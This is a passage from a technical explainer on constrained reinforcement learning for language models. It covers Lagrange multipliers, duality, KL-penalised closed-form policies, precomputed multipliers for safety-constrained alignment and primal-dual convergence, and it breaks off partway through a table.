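The optimal multipliers determine the best attainable task reward, but they don't give the developer a policy that attains it. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the highest value of L in the two-response problem is 0.4, which equals the task reward of the constrained optimum. This equality, called strong duality, holds for constrained decision problems in general.

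An optimal policy often needs little randomness. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result of Feinberg and Rothblum that a problem with W constraints has an optimal solution that mixes W + 1 deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in a single state. Constraints that the best policy meets with room to spare don't add to this number. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) attributes to Feinberg and Shwartz the result that, with one constraint and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. The two-response problem has only one state with a choice, so randomness there affects everything the policy does.

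### Szepesvári's example and the rock-paper-scissors analogy

Szepesvári's counterexample has two states, left and right. On the left, the policy can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 in task reward and −1 in constrained reward. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 in both rewards. Only the first step counts (γ = 0), and the average constrained reward must be at least 0.

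*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. Always moving right gives a task reward of 1 but a constrained reward of −0.5. Always staying satisfies the constraint but gives a task reward of only 0.25. The single best policy stays with probability 2/3, which gives a task reward of 0.5 and a constrained reward of 0. The best policy can still be random when future steps count. With γ = 1/4 and a 7/9 probability of starting on the left, it stays with probability 1/2.

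In this example, unlike the two-response problem, the correct probability depends on how often the policy starts on the left. If it started there three times in five, the correct probability would be 1/3 instead of 2/3. An ordinary decision problem always has one policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained one may not. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so a policy that only just meets an average threshold on one mix of prompts can miss it on another.

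Szepesvári uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why the correct multipliers are not enough. If Bob chooses each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so always playing rock is as good a reply as any. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. Alice's equilibrium strategy is to mix all three moves equally, because Bob can exploit any other strategy by changing his own.

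Alice corresponds to the policy and Bob to the multipliers. Fixing the multipliers at their optimal values is like telling Alice that Bob will always play each move a third of the time. She then has no reason to mix. In the two-response problem, "always A" is a good reply to λ = 1, but λ would rise immediately if it were not fixed.

### Tasks that no fixed reward can specify

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a task where no set of weights works, whether the optimal multipliers or any others. An agent moves between a base, R_0, and two regions it must monitor, R_1 and R_2. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves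 with a fair coin at every step solves the task exactly, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

The composite reward is 1 for a step at the base, λ_1 for a step in R_1 and λ_2 for a step in R_2. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to base at every opportunity, so it spends half its time there and too little in the two regions. If λ_1 is above 1 and larger than λ_2, the agent should move to R_1 and stay there, and likewise for R_2. If both weights equal 1, every step gives the same reward, so all policies are equally good.

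Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that fixed weights cannot. This is right if "solve" means that maximising the composite reward is guaranteed to yield a correct policy. The correct policy can still maximise a weighted sum. They prove that it always does so at the optimal multipliers, and in the monitoring task it is one of the policies that tie when both weights are 1. They call this "a tautology that provides no information about how to find the optimal policy".

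*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) goes further in that it covers every fixed reward on states and actions, including rewards that are not weighted sums of the original ones. It studies convex decision problems, in which the goal is to minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the occupancy measure. These include constrained problems, imitating an expert's behaviour and visiting all states as evenly as possible. The paper proves that, for some of these problems, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the original goal. The proof is that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but no deterministic policy is optimal when the goal is to spread visits evenly.

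The two-response problem illustrates this. Whatever numbers a designer attaches to A and B, the policy always picks the response that scores higher, unless they tie. Passing each reward through a curve before adding, as in the utility-inspired method, doesn't change this, because each response still receives a fixed number. A reward attached to one response at a time cannot single out the policy with the right average over many responses, because that average is a property of the whole policy.

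Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Zahavy and colleagues preserve a version of it by letting the reward change during training. In their method, one player trains the policy on the current reward and another revises the reward in response. The average of the policies from all rounds approaches the solution, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

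### Keeping the multipliers running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that the multipliers should keep changing even after training. Their method gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. During training, the policy learns the best behaviour for many different values of the multipliers, without any constraint updates. During use, the ordinary update rule adjusts the multipliers while the policy runs.

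In the two-response problem, this policy picks A when λ is below 1 and B when λ is above 1. With a step size of 0.1, each A raises λ by 0.06 and each B lowers it by 0.04. Starting from λ = 0.97, the replies are A, B, A, B, B, which return λ to 0.97, and the cycle repeats. Two in five replies are A, which is exactly the right share, although the policy for any single λ is deterministic and wrong by itself.

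Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works in general if some policy meets every constraint by some margin, the rewards are bounded, and the measured rewards are unbiased. The long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability 1, and the task reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B bounds how far any reward can be from its threshold. They also tested a harder monitoring task, in which an agent moves around a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs met all four requirements.

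Standard joint training on the three-state task shows why they want the policy to learn in advance. The policy again kept switching between extremes and met the constraints only on average, but it had to relearn its behaviour after every change of direction. In the run they plot, λ_1 passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

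With this approach, the style of a chatbot's answer to one user would depend on the answers other users had recently received. That may be acceptable for a budget on computing costs, but it would be strange for a limit on harmful replies. Instead of using multipliers, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running record of past constraint satisfaction to the state and bases part of the reward on how that record changes. The impossibility results don't rule this out, since they concern fixed rewards on the original states.

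### When mixing is not available

Fixed weights can also fail in another way if the system being trained cannot randomise. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper in favour of constraints over fixed penalties, gives an example with a single number x between 0 and π/2. The aim is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.52, where cos x is about 0.87.

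Minimising cos x + c sin x with a fixed weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit. With c above 1, it gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit with room to spare but makes cos x equal to 1. At c = 1 both endpoints total 1, while the correct answer has a worse total of about 1.37. The optimal multiplier is about 0.58, but fixing c at that value gives x = π/2, which violates the limit. In the two-response problem the right policy at least ties for the best total, but here the correct answer does not.

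The difference is that x has to be a single number. A system that could choose x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half would have an average sine of 0.5 and an average cost of 0.5, far better than 0.87. Allowing mixing turns the problem back into a tie at c = 1. A language model can mix because it samples its replies, so the tie is usually the relevant failure. But if a developer deploys the model with sampling switched off, it always gives its most probable reply, and p = 0.4 becomes "always B".

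Szepesvári mentions some reasons to want a deterministic policy anyway: accountability, reproducibility and the difficulty of explaining why a customer was shown something chosen at random. But the gap between the best deterministic policy and the best random one can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst. Finding out whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

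### When fixed weights are good enough

The argument depends on the constraint being an average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) considers constraints that must hold at every step, even in the worst case. Randomising doesn't help there, because every action the policy might take has to be safe by itself, and a deterministic optimum exists. If every reply in the two-response problem had to be brief, the solution would be "always B", and any fixed weight above 1 would produce it. Many safety rules are more like this than like a 60% quota.

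Extreme thresholds cause little trouble either. *ReLOAD* explains that a threshold near the highest or lowest attainable value lets one reward dominate, so the problem becomes nearly an ordinary one. In the two-response problem with a threshold of 0.99, the best policy picks A 1% of the time, so "always B" loses only 0.01 of task reward. With a threshold of 0.01, "always A" misses the target by 0.01. The loss is serious only for thresholds between these extremes.

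Fixed weights also work when the composite reward has a single maximiser at the optimal multipliers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the constrained solution is always among the maximisers, so a single maximiser must be the solution. They expect such cases to be the exception, since constrained problems often have random optima.

With many different prompts, though, a fixed weight may usually solve the constrained problem, or nearly solve it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts. On each of them B earns (0, 1) as before, but A earns a task reward that rises in equal steps from about 0.5 on the first prompt to about 1.5 on the last. A fixed weight of 1.1 makes the policy choose B on the 600 prompts where A's task reward is below 1.1, and A on the other 400. The average of r_1 is exactly 0.6, and the policy gives up detail where doing so loses the least task reward, so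 it solves the constrained problem without randomness. An error in the weight also has a limited effect, since at 1.11 the policy would choose B on 610 prompts instead of 600. If the threshold were 0.6005, the best policy would have to randomise on only one of the 1,000 prompts.

The two-response problem is so fragile because all its replies have the same exchange rate between the two rewards. The rate presumably varies across real prompts, which would make the jump from "always A" to "always B" more gradual. But if both rewards are always 0 or 1, and on many prompts the model can reliably earn either but not both, those prompts all have an exchange rate of exactly 1 and the jump is sharp again.

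Even a weight that works can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more, so none hit the target. A learned multiplier hit it for 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search between two of the weights might well have succeeded. In another task, where half of a network's parameters had to be zero, a bisection search found an acceptable weight in seven training runs. Seven runs take little compute for a small classifier but a great deal for a large language model. A single run that learns the weight and the policy together could supply the weight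 instead, but the developer would then already have a policy.

Curvature also produces a single maximiser. In the earlier example with task reward −x², fixing λ at 1.01 instead of the optimal 1 only moves x from 0.5 to 0.505. More generally, Ramirez and colleagues state that the correct fixed weights recover the solution of a convex problem, and only that solution if the objective is strictly convex. The two-response problem has no curvature, but a KL penalty would add some.

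## Does a KL penalty make fixed weights work after all?

In theory, fixed weights do work with a KL penalty, which language-model training usually includes. The penalty removes the tie that made fixed weights fail in the two-response problem. Each set of multipliers then has exactly one best policy, and at the optimal multipliers that policy solves the constrained problem. But when the penalty is weak, the developer may have to know the optimal multipliers very accurately.

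### Each set of weights has one best policy

Write r_λ(x, y) = r_0(x, y) + Σ λ_i r_i(x, y) for the composite reward. On a single prompt x, with the multipliers fixed, training looks for the distribution q over responses that maximises

F(q) = E_q[r_λ(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ π_0)

where E_q is the average over responses drawn from q. The answer is

π_λ(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(r_λ(x, y)/β) / Z_λ(x)

This policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

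Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give a short proof. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives r_λ = β log(π_λ/π_0) + β log Z_λ. Substituting this into F(q) gives

F(q) = β log Z_λ(x) − β KL(q ‖ π_λ)

The first term is the same for every q. The divergence in the second term is zero when q equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the only maximiser.

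The penalised objective is strictly concave, which also explains why ties disappear. Strict concavity means that a mixture of two different policies scores higher than the average of their scores, so if two policies tied for the best score, a mixture of them would beat both, which is impossible.

The solution to the constrained problem maximises L at the optimal multipliers, by the definition of a saddle point, and with the KL penalty it is the only policy that does. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that a saddle point exists as long as some policy exceeds every threshold. A developer who knows the optimal multipliers can then run ordinary training on a fixed composite reward, and exact optimisation will return the solution to the constrained problem.

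*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) repeats the warning about the "scalarization fallacy" for this same penalised problem. The warning still applies to guessed multipliers but not to the optimal ones, since the paper's own formula for the constrained solution is π_λ at the optimal multiplier.

This weakens one explanation for the dialogue results. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO make the negative KL divergence the task reward, so their objective is strictly concave whenever the KL term has some weight. In the formula that combines their advantages, that weight is 2 − w_1 − w_2. With the weights fixed, the best policy is therefore proportional to

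π_0(y|x) exp[(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2) / (2 − w_1 − w_2)]

where r_1 is METEOR and r_2 is intent. Ties can return only if both weights reach 1 and the KL term drops out. Otherwise, a new run with the final weights held constant should end at the same policy, provided that the optimiser finds the maximum. The PPO baseline also had a KL penalty. The advantage of the learned weights must therefore have come at least partly from something else, such as better values for the weights or an easier route to the maximum.

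### Finding the multipliers without training a policy

Knowing the best policy for each λ also gives the value that it attains. The dual function D(λ) is the highest value of L for a given λ, and substituting π_λ gives

D(λ) = β E_x[log Z_λ(x)] − Σ λ_i θ_i

where E_x is the average over prompts. The optimal multipliers are the non-negative ones that minimise D. Computing D requires the scores of responses from the starting model, because Z_λ(x) is the average of exp(r_λ/β) over such responses. It doesn't require a trained policy.

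The slope of D with respect to λ_i is the average of r_i under π_λ, minus θ_i. This is the same quantity that drives the multiplier update in joint training, except that it refers to the best policy for the current λ instead of whatever policy training has reached so far. The second derivative is

∂²D/∂λ_i² = (1/β) E_x[variance of r_i under π_λ]

A variance can't be negative, so D is convex and has no false minima. With one constraint, raising λ never lowers the average constrained score. A developer can therefore find the optimal λ by bisection, halving the search range according to whether the score at its midpoint is above or below the threshold.

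In the two-response problem, suppose the starting model chooses A and B equally often. The composite scores are 1 for A and λ for B, so the chance of A is σ((1 − λ)/β). The threshold requires a chance of 0.4, which means that (1 − λ)/β must equal log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.405. The optimal multiplier is therefore 1 + 0.405β, and the dual function is

D(λ) = β log[(exp(1/β) + exp(λ/β))/2] − 0.6λ

Without the penalty, D has a sharp corner at λ = 1, where the policy jumps from "always A" to "always B". The penalty rounds off this corner, and the curve gets tighter as β gets smaller.

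### Weak penalties and small errors

The second derivative is also the rate at which the average constrained score changes with λ, so it shows how much an error in a multiplier matters. Dividing β by 100 would make the policy 100 times as sensitive to such an error if the variance stayed the same. In the two-response problem, the variance at the solution is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so an error of 0.02 in λ should change the share of B by about 0.005 when β = 1 and by about 0.48 when β = 0.01. The exact change in the second case is somewhat smaller, because the variance shrinks as the policy approaches "always B".

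| β | Optimal λ | Share of B if λ is 0.02 too low | Share of B if λ is 0.02 too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.405 | 0.595 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 | 1.041 | 0.551 | 0.647 |
| 0.01 | 1.004 | 0.169 | 0.917 |

The target in every row is 0.60. At β = 1, a developer could find a good enough weight with a few trial runs. At β = 0.01, a correct fixed weight still exists in theory, but it is nearly useless in practice because a 2% error in the weight moves the share of brief replies from 60% to 92% or 17%. A developer who set λ to exactly 1, the answer to the unpenalised problem, would get 50% at every β.

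Whether a given β is weak depends on the scale of the rewards, since the formula uses only the ratio r_λ/β. A β of 0.1 with scores that differ by ten points has the same effect as a β of 0.01 with scores that differ by one point. Training without a KL penalty brings back the original tie.

The two-response problem is again a worst case. In the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, exchange rates vary, so with β = 0.01 most prompts have a clear winner and almost no variance. A small change in λ therefore affects only the few prompts near a tie. An error of 0.02 in λ moves the share of B from 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.92 when all the prompts are identical. A weak penalty is therefore most dangerous when many prompts offer nearly the same trade-off.

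### Computing the multipliers first and training once

Huang and colleagues turned the dual function into a two-stage training method to avoid joint training, which they say takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Each constraint requires a minimum improvement over the starting model, such as a rise of at least b points in the average safety score. The reward model's arbitrary zero therefore doesn't matter, because adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the improvement.

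MoCAN, the version with reward models, first samples responses from the starting model and scores each one for helpfulness and safety. It then minimises D numerically on these stored scores. D has only one unknown per constraint, so this step takes far less computation than training a language model. The developer can reuse the scores to find the multipliers for a different margin or β.

The second stage trains the policy on the composite reward. Any reinforcement learning method would do, but MoCAN uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a reinforcement learning loop. DPO relies on the rearranged formula from the proof, r_λ = β log(π_λ/π_0) + β log Z_λ. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, which then depends only on how much the policy has changed their probabilities.

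MoCAN draws two responses to a prompt and randomly labels one as preferred, choosing the first with probability σ(r_λ(first) − r_λ(second)). Training then fits the policy's probabilities to these artificial preferences.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B that gives both safe and unsafe replies. They used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, and the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. They computed multipliers for eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4 points and trained a model with each one. The dual function predicted the trained models' safety improvements well, and the models came close to satisfying their constraints. With a single constraint, then, a multiplier computed in advance and held fixed worked roughly as the theory predicts.

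With GPT-4-turbo as the judge and β = 0.1, the MoCAN models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than the other models tested, including ordinary DPO models and the jointly trained model from Safe RLHF. However, the Safe RLHF model was trained with PPO and the MoCAN models with DPO, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from how each method chose its multiplier.

A second version, PECAN, needs human preference labels but no reward models. It trains one model for helpfulness and one for safety with DPO, then uses the changes in their log-probabilities as scores. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to log-probabilities that didn't reflect the true preferences accurately. With one constraint, PECAN needs three rounds of DPO in total, so "one-shot" describes only the final stage.

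Wachi and colleagues use the same closed form to split training into steps. Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b), the constrained solution is

π⋆(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) exp(λ⋆ g(x, y)/β)

where π_r is the best policy for helpfulness alone and g is the safety score. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then train the result for safety, with a KL coefficient of β/λ⋆ in the second step. The order makes no difference in theory. Each step can use its own dataset and algorithm, which helps when nobody has labelled the same responses for both qualities. Wachi and colleagues report that their models improved on Safe RLHF in both helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from Alpaca-7B.

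### Using the multiplier only when the model answers

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and apply the composite reward while generating answers. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the frozen model writes N complete answers and a scoring rule picks one. The developer still has to choose λ. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) considers a similar constrained problem and notes that solving for the multiplier iteratively takes too much computation during generation.

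Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, avoids this by computing λ once, ahead of time. As in Safe RLHF, each answer has a helpfulness reward r and a harm cost c, and the average cost has an upper limit. The composite score is r − λc. To find λ, they sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and ran a bisection search on the dual function.

With Llama-3.2-3B and best-of-20 sampling, a cost limit of −4 gave a multiplier λ of about 0.6 and an average cost of −4.13. (Lower costs are safer, and zero has no special meaning here.) Tightening the limit to −4.25 raised λ to 1.66, and −4.5 raised it to 17.4. No multiplier could bring the average cost down to −5. The sensitivity formula explains the steep rise. As the policy nears the lowest attainable cost, it puts nearly all its probability on the safest answers, so the variance of the cost falls and λ must grow enormously to lower the average cost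 slightly further. An error of 0.1 in λ would matter much less at a limit of −4.5 than at −4.

Best-of-N sampling differs from drawing an answer from π_λ because it always takes the top-scoring answer in a small sample. This may partly explain why the average cost ended about 0.13 below most of the limits that mattered. Methods that steer the model token by token depart further from π_λ. The ideal probability of the next token depends on every way the answer could continue, which is infeasible to compute, so Chittepu and colleagues call their multiplier a heuristic for these methods.

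Best-of-N with the computed multiplier had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that left the model frozen. But a jointly trained Safe RLHF model did better, whether the answers were rated by separate reward and cost models or by GPT-4o-mini. This is weak evidence for joint optimisation, because Safe RLHF changed the model's weights, while LARA could only choose among answers the model already gave.

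GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N answers also hardly changed with λ. Across all methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini conflates the two qualities, and they recommend relying on the reward and cost models. Their conclusion is plausible, but it is still unclear how much of the trade-off a human reader would notice.

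### Errors in the reward models

The multipliers found from the dual function are right for the scores used to compute them, but those scores may be wrong. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) analyzes how such errors spread. In the paper's setting, two groups of people compare the same pairs of responses. Training should serve the first group as well as possible while guaranteeing the second a minimum average reward. The learner has only a fixed set of comparisons.

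The method fits one reward model per group and then minimises the dual function, using π_λ as the policy throughout. Suppose the estimated rewards are off by at most ε_1 for the first group and ε_2 for the second. Once the numerical search has converged, the policy misses the true threshold by at most ε_2. The penalised task reward falls short of the optimum by at most

min(2ε_1, ε_1²/(2β)) + R ε_2

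where R is an upper limit on the multiplier. If both errors are 0.1, β is 1 and R is 2, the first group's reward model accounts for a loss of at most 0.005 and the second group's for at most 0.2. So in this case the developer would gain more from extra comparisons by the second group. When β is only 0.01, the first term rises to 0.2 as well, which is another way in which a weak penalty leaves less room for error.

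Errors in the task reward don't appear in the bound on the violation because a multiplier computed from the same reward offsets them. In the two-response problem, if the reward model gives A a task reward of 1.02 instead of 1, the dual function returns a multiplier that is 0.02 higher, and training on the same inflated reward still gives 60% B. But if the developer computes λ with the inflated reward and trains with a corrected one, the multiplier is too high, and at β = 0.01 the share of B rises to 92%. The developer therefore has to recompute a fixed multiplier whenever any reward model changes.

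Latham and Moharrami also offer a cautious variant that raises the threshold by ε_2 before solving. If a policy exists that satisfies the stricter threshold by some margin, the method returns one that satisfies the original threshold with high probability, with some loss of task reward. The guarantee assumes that the rewards are linear in a known set of features and that the comparisons cover those features adequately. In their main experiment, they only shifted probability between two existing responses per prompt, without training a language model, and measured success with the same learned scores that they optimised. On those scores, the average shortfall fell from 0.24 to 0.0006.

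Huang and colleagues prove a comparable result, in which the loss in the objective is proportional to the error in the task reward, and the constraint violation to the error in the safety score. They measure both errors on pairs of responses from the starting model, but the trained policy favours responses with high scores, including those whose scores are too high. This is overoptimisation, and a correct multiplier does not prevent it.

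### Too few samples

Computing the dual function requires averaging exp(r_λ/β) over all possible responses, and a finite sample may miss the responses that contribute most to that average. Huang and colleagues found that the computed multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. They advise giving the number of responses per prompt priority over the number of prompts.

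A variation on the two-response problem shows how this happens. Suppose the starting model gives the brief response B only 1% of the time, and β = 1. The multiplier that makes 60% of replies brief is now about 6.0, because A is so much more likely than B under the starting model. With 20 samples per prompt, 82% of prompts have no B in their sample. Reweighting a sample can't add a response that isn't in it, so the estimated share of B can't exceed 18% however high λ goes, and the 60% threshold looks unreachable.

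With 100 samples per prompt, 63% of prompts have at least one B. The threshold now looks barely reachable, and the estimated multiplier is about 8.2. A model trained exactly with that weight would be brief 93% of the time instead of 60%. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimate is about 6.1. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because every prompt has the same defect.

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on this sampling error that falls only with the square root of the number of responses per prompt but grows exponentially as β shrinks. If S is the largest possible size of the composite score, one term contains the factor exp(4S/β). For S = 1, this is about 55 when β = 1 and about 3,000 when β = 0.5. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually much smaller. But they still grow as β shrinks, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the starting model,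 towards responses that a sample from that model rarely contains.

### When the trained model misses the ideal policy

The closed form gives the best of all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some policies, and training may stop before it reaches the best of those. A precomputed multiplier doesn't correct for either limit. In the variation where the starting model gives 1% brief replies, the ideal policy raises the log-odds of B by 5.0. If training achieves only 90% of that change, 48% of replies are brief instead of 60%. With the original, evenly split starting model, the same 90% would give 59%, so the size of the error depends on how far the policy has to move.

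Repeated dual updates can correct such a shortfall. Li and colleagues contrast the one-shot approach with a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues. That method trains the language model on the current composite reward, measures how far it is from meeting the constraints, adjusts the multipliers and trains again. Because the measurements are taken on the trained network, they include the effects of imperfect training. In the example, the method would measure 48%, raise λ and retrain until the network itself reached 60%. In theory, a gap remains that depends on how well the network can represent the policies it needs.

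Repetition requires another round of training for each update, whereas the one-shot method needs only stored scores and a single final run. Repetition also can't repair a faulty reward model, because the constraint is still measured with that model's scores. The two approaches can be combined by using the dual function to find a starting value for λ, then correcting it with one or two further rounds. This makes most sense when the KL penalty is weak or the required behaviour is rare in the starting model, because the precomputed value is least reliable then.

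Joint training takes less computation per multiplier update, since it changes the policy only slightly before each one. But the policy is then usually not the best one for the current multipliers, so the measured shortfall is no longer D's slope. Huang and colleagues warn that these inaccurate slopes can lead to poor convergence, and the convexity of D doesn't by itself guarantee that the policy and the multipliers will both converge.

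## What is proved about joint training reaching a saddle point?

Under mild conditions, a saddle point exists, and the averages of the policies and multipliers during joint training approach such a point. The plain update rules do not guarantee this for the final policy, which developers normally deploy. In the two-response problem, the policy and multiplier move away from the solution under these rules, while their averages stay close to it.

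### Existence

The average rewards are linear in the occupancy measure, and so are the conditions that an occupancy measure must meet. A CMDP therefore maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, which makes it a linear program. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to recover a policy from the solution ν. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability ν(s, a) / Σ ν(s, a′), where the sum is over all actions a′ in that state.

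Small problems can be solved with this linear program, but a language model's states are texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, so the program would be too large to write down. It still matters for theory, because every linear program with an optimal solution also has optimal multipliers, and the two together form a saddle point.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that strong duality also holds for continuous states and actions. The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded and that at least one policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition).

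Their proof shows that P(θ), the best task reward attainable at threshold θ, is concave. If the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different thresholds are mixed equally, the mixture meets the threshold halfway between them and earns the average of the two policies' task rewards. The best policy for the halfway threshold does at least as well, so P is concave. Strong duality then follows from a standard theorem. In the two-response problem, P(θ) = 1 − θ has slope −1, so the optimal multiplier is 1, the negative of the slope.

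Slater's condition also limits how large the optimal multiplier can be, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose some policy π_s exceeds the threshold by ξ. At the optimal multiplier λ⋆, its Lagrangian is v_0(π_s) + λ⋆ξ, which can't exceed the optimum v_0(π⋆). Therefore

λ⋆ ≤ [v_0(π⋆) − v_0(π_s)] / ξ

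In the two-response problem, "always B" exceeds the threshold by 0.4 and earns no task reward, while the optimal policy earns 0.4. The bound is 0.4/0.4 = 1, which here equals λ⋆. A developer can use such a bound to cap the multipliers during training.

Without Slater's condition, a saddle point may not exist. If the threshold in the two-response problem were 1, every reply would have to be brief, and the condition would fail because no policy could exceed the threshold. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy for any finite multiplier still gives A some probability, so it violates the constraint.

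Strong duality can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the constraint applies to the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears if the transition probabilities are known. A positive gap here means that the best value of the dual function is higher than any policy can attain.

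### What a neural network loses

A neural network can't represent every policy, so some of the guarantee is lost. Suppose that for every policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. Paternain and colleagues prove that the best dual value then falls short of the ideal by at most

(B_0 + ΛB) ε / (1 − γ)

Here B_0 and B are the largest possible sizes of the task reward and the constrained rewards, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter problem. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, Λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 100.

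Paternain and colleagues caution that many networks used in reinforcement learning output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, so they can't closely approximate every policy. The assumption that a network can do so is more plausible for a language model, which outputs a separate probability for each token.

They also analyse an algorithm that trains the policy almost fully, updates the multipliers once, and repeats. It needs at most |λ_0 − λ⋆|² / (2ηε′) multiplier updates, where η is the step size and ε′ the desired accuracy. For λ_0 = 0, λ⋆ = 1, η = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.01, the bound is 500 updates, each with its own round of policy training. Even then, some error remains from the step size and from imperfect training.

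The theorem concerns the dual value D(λ), not the policy, although the paper describes the result as convergence to the optimal solution. In the two-response problem, D(0.99) is 0.406, close to the optimum of 0.4, but the best policy at λ = 0.99 is "always A", which violates the constraint completely.

Their experiment doesn't test this difficulty much. An agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges, and could use the shorter, unsafe one at most 1% of the time. The duality gap vanished when the algorithm computed the exact best path for each multiplier, and shrank more slowly when it took a single policy-gradient step instead. But the 1% limit is so strict that always taking the safe bridge is nearly optimal, so the agent hardly needs to randomise.

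### Why the averages approach a saddle point

Joint training updates the multipliers without first finding the best policy for their current values, so its guarantee needs a different argument, which comes from the theory of repeated games. Regret is how much better a player would have done over T rounds by always making the single choice that was best in hindsight. A method is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero. For a linear game on bounded sets, gradient steps with a size proportional to 1/√T achieve regret that grows as √T.

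Let R_π be the regret of the policy updates and R_λ that of the multiplier updates:

R_π = max_π Σ L(π, λ_t) − Σ L(π_t, λ_t)

R_λ = Σ L(π_t, λ_t) − min_λ Σ L(π_t, λ)

Adding the two lines cancels the total that both contain. Since L is linear in λ and in the occupancy measure, each remaining sum equals T times the value of L at an average. With π̄ for the average policy and λ̄ for the average multiplier,

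max_π L(π, λ̄) − min_λ L(π̄, λ) = (R_π + R_λ) / T

The left side is the total amount the two players could gain by deviating from (π̄, λ̄). It is never negative and equals zero only at a saddle point. If both regrets grow as √T, it shrinks as 1/√T. The argument needs an upper limit on λ because otherwise any violation by π̄ would make the minimum infinitely negative.

Nothing in this derivation restricts the last pair (π_T, λ_T). In the two-response problem it is easy to compute where that pair goes. The slope of L = p + λ(0.4 − p) is 1 − λ with respect to p and 0.4 − p with respect to λ. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent-ascent updates both at once:

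p ← p + 0.1(1 − λ)

λ ← λ + 0.1(p − 0.4)

The distances from the solution are u = p − 0.4 and w = λ − 1. Each step changes them to u − 0.1w and w + 0.1u. The squares of these new values add up to 1.01(u² + w²), because the cross terms cancel. So the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% at every step, whatever the starting point. Each step also rotates the point (u, w) around the solution by about 5.7 degrees, so a full loop takes about 63 steps.

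| Step | Probability of A (p) | Multiplier (λ) | Distance from (0.4, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
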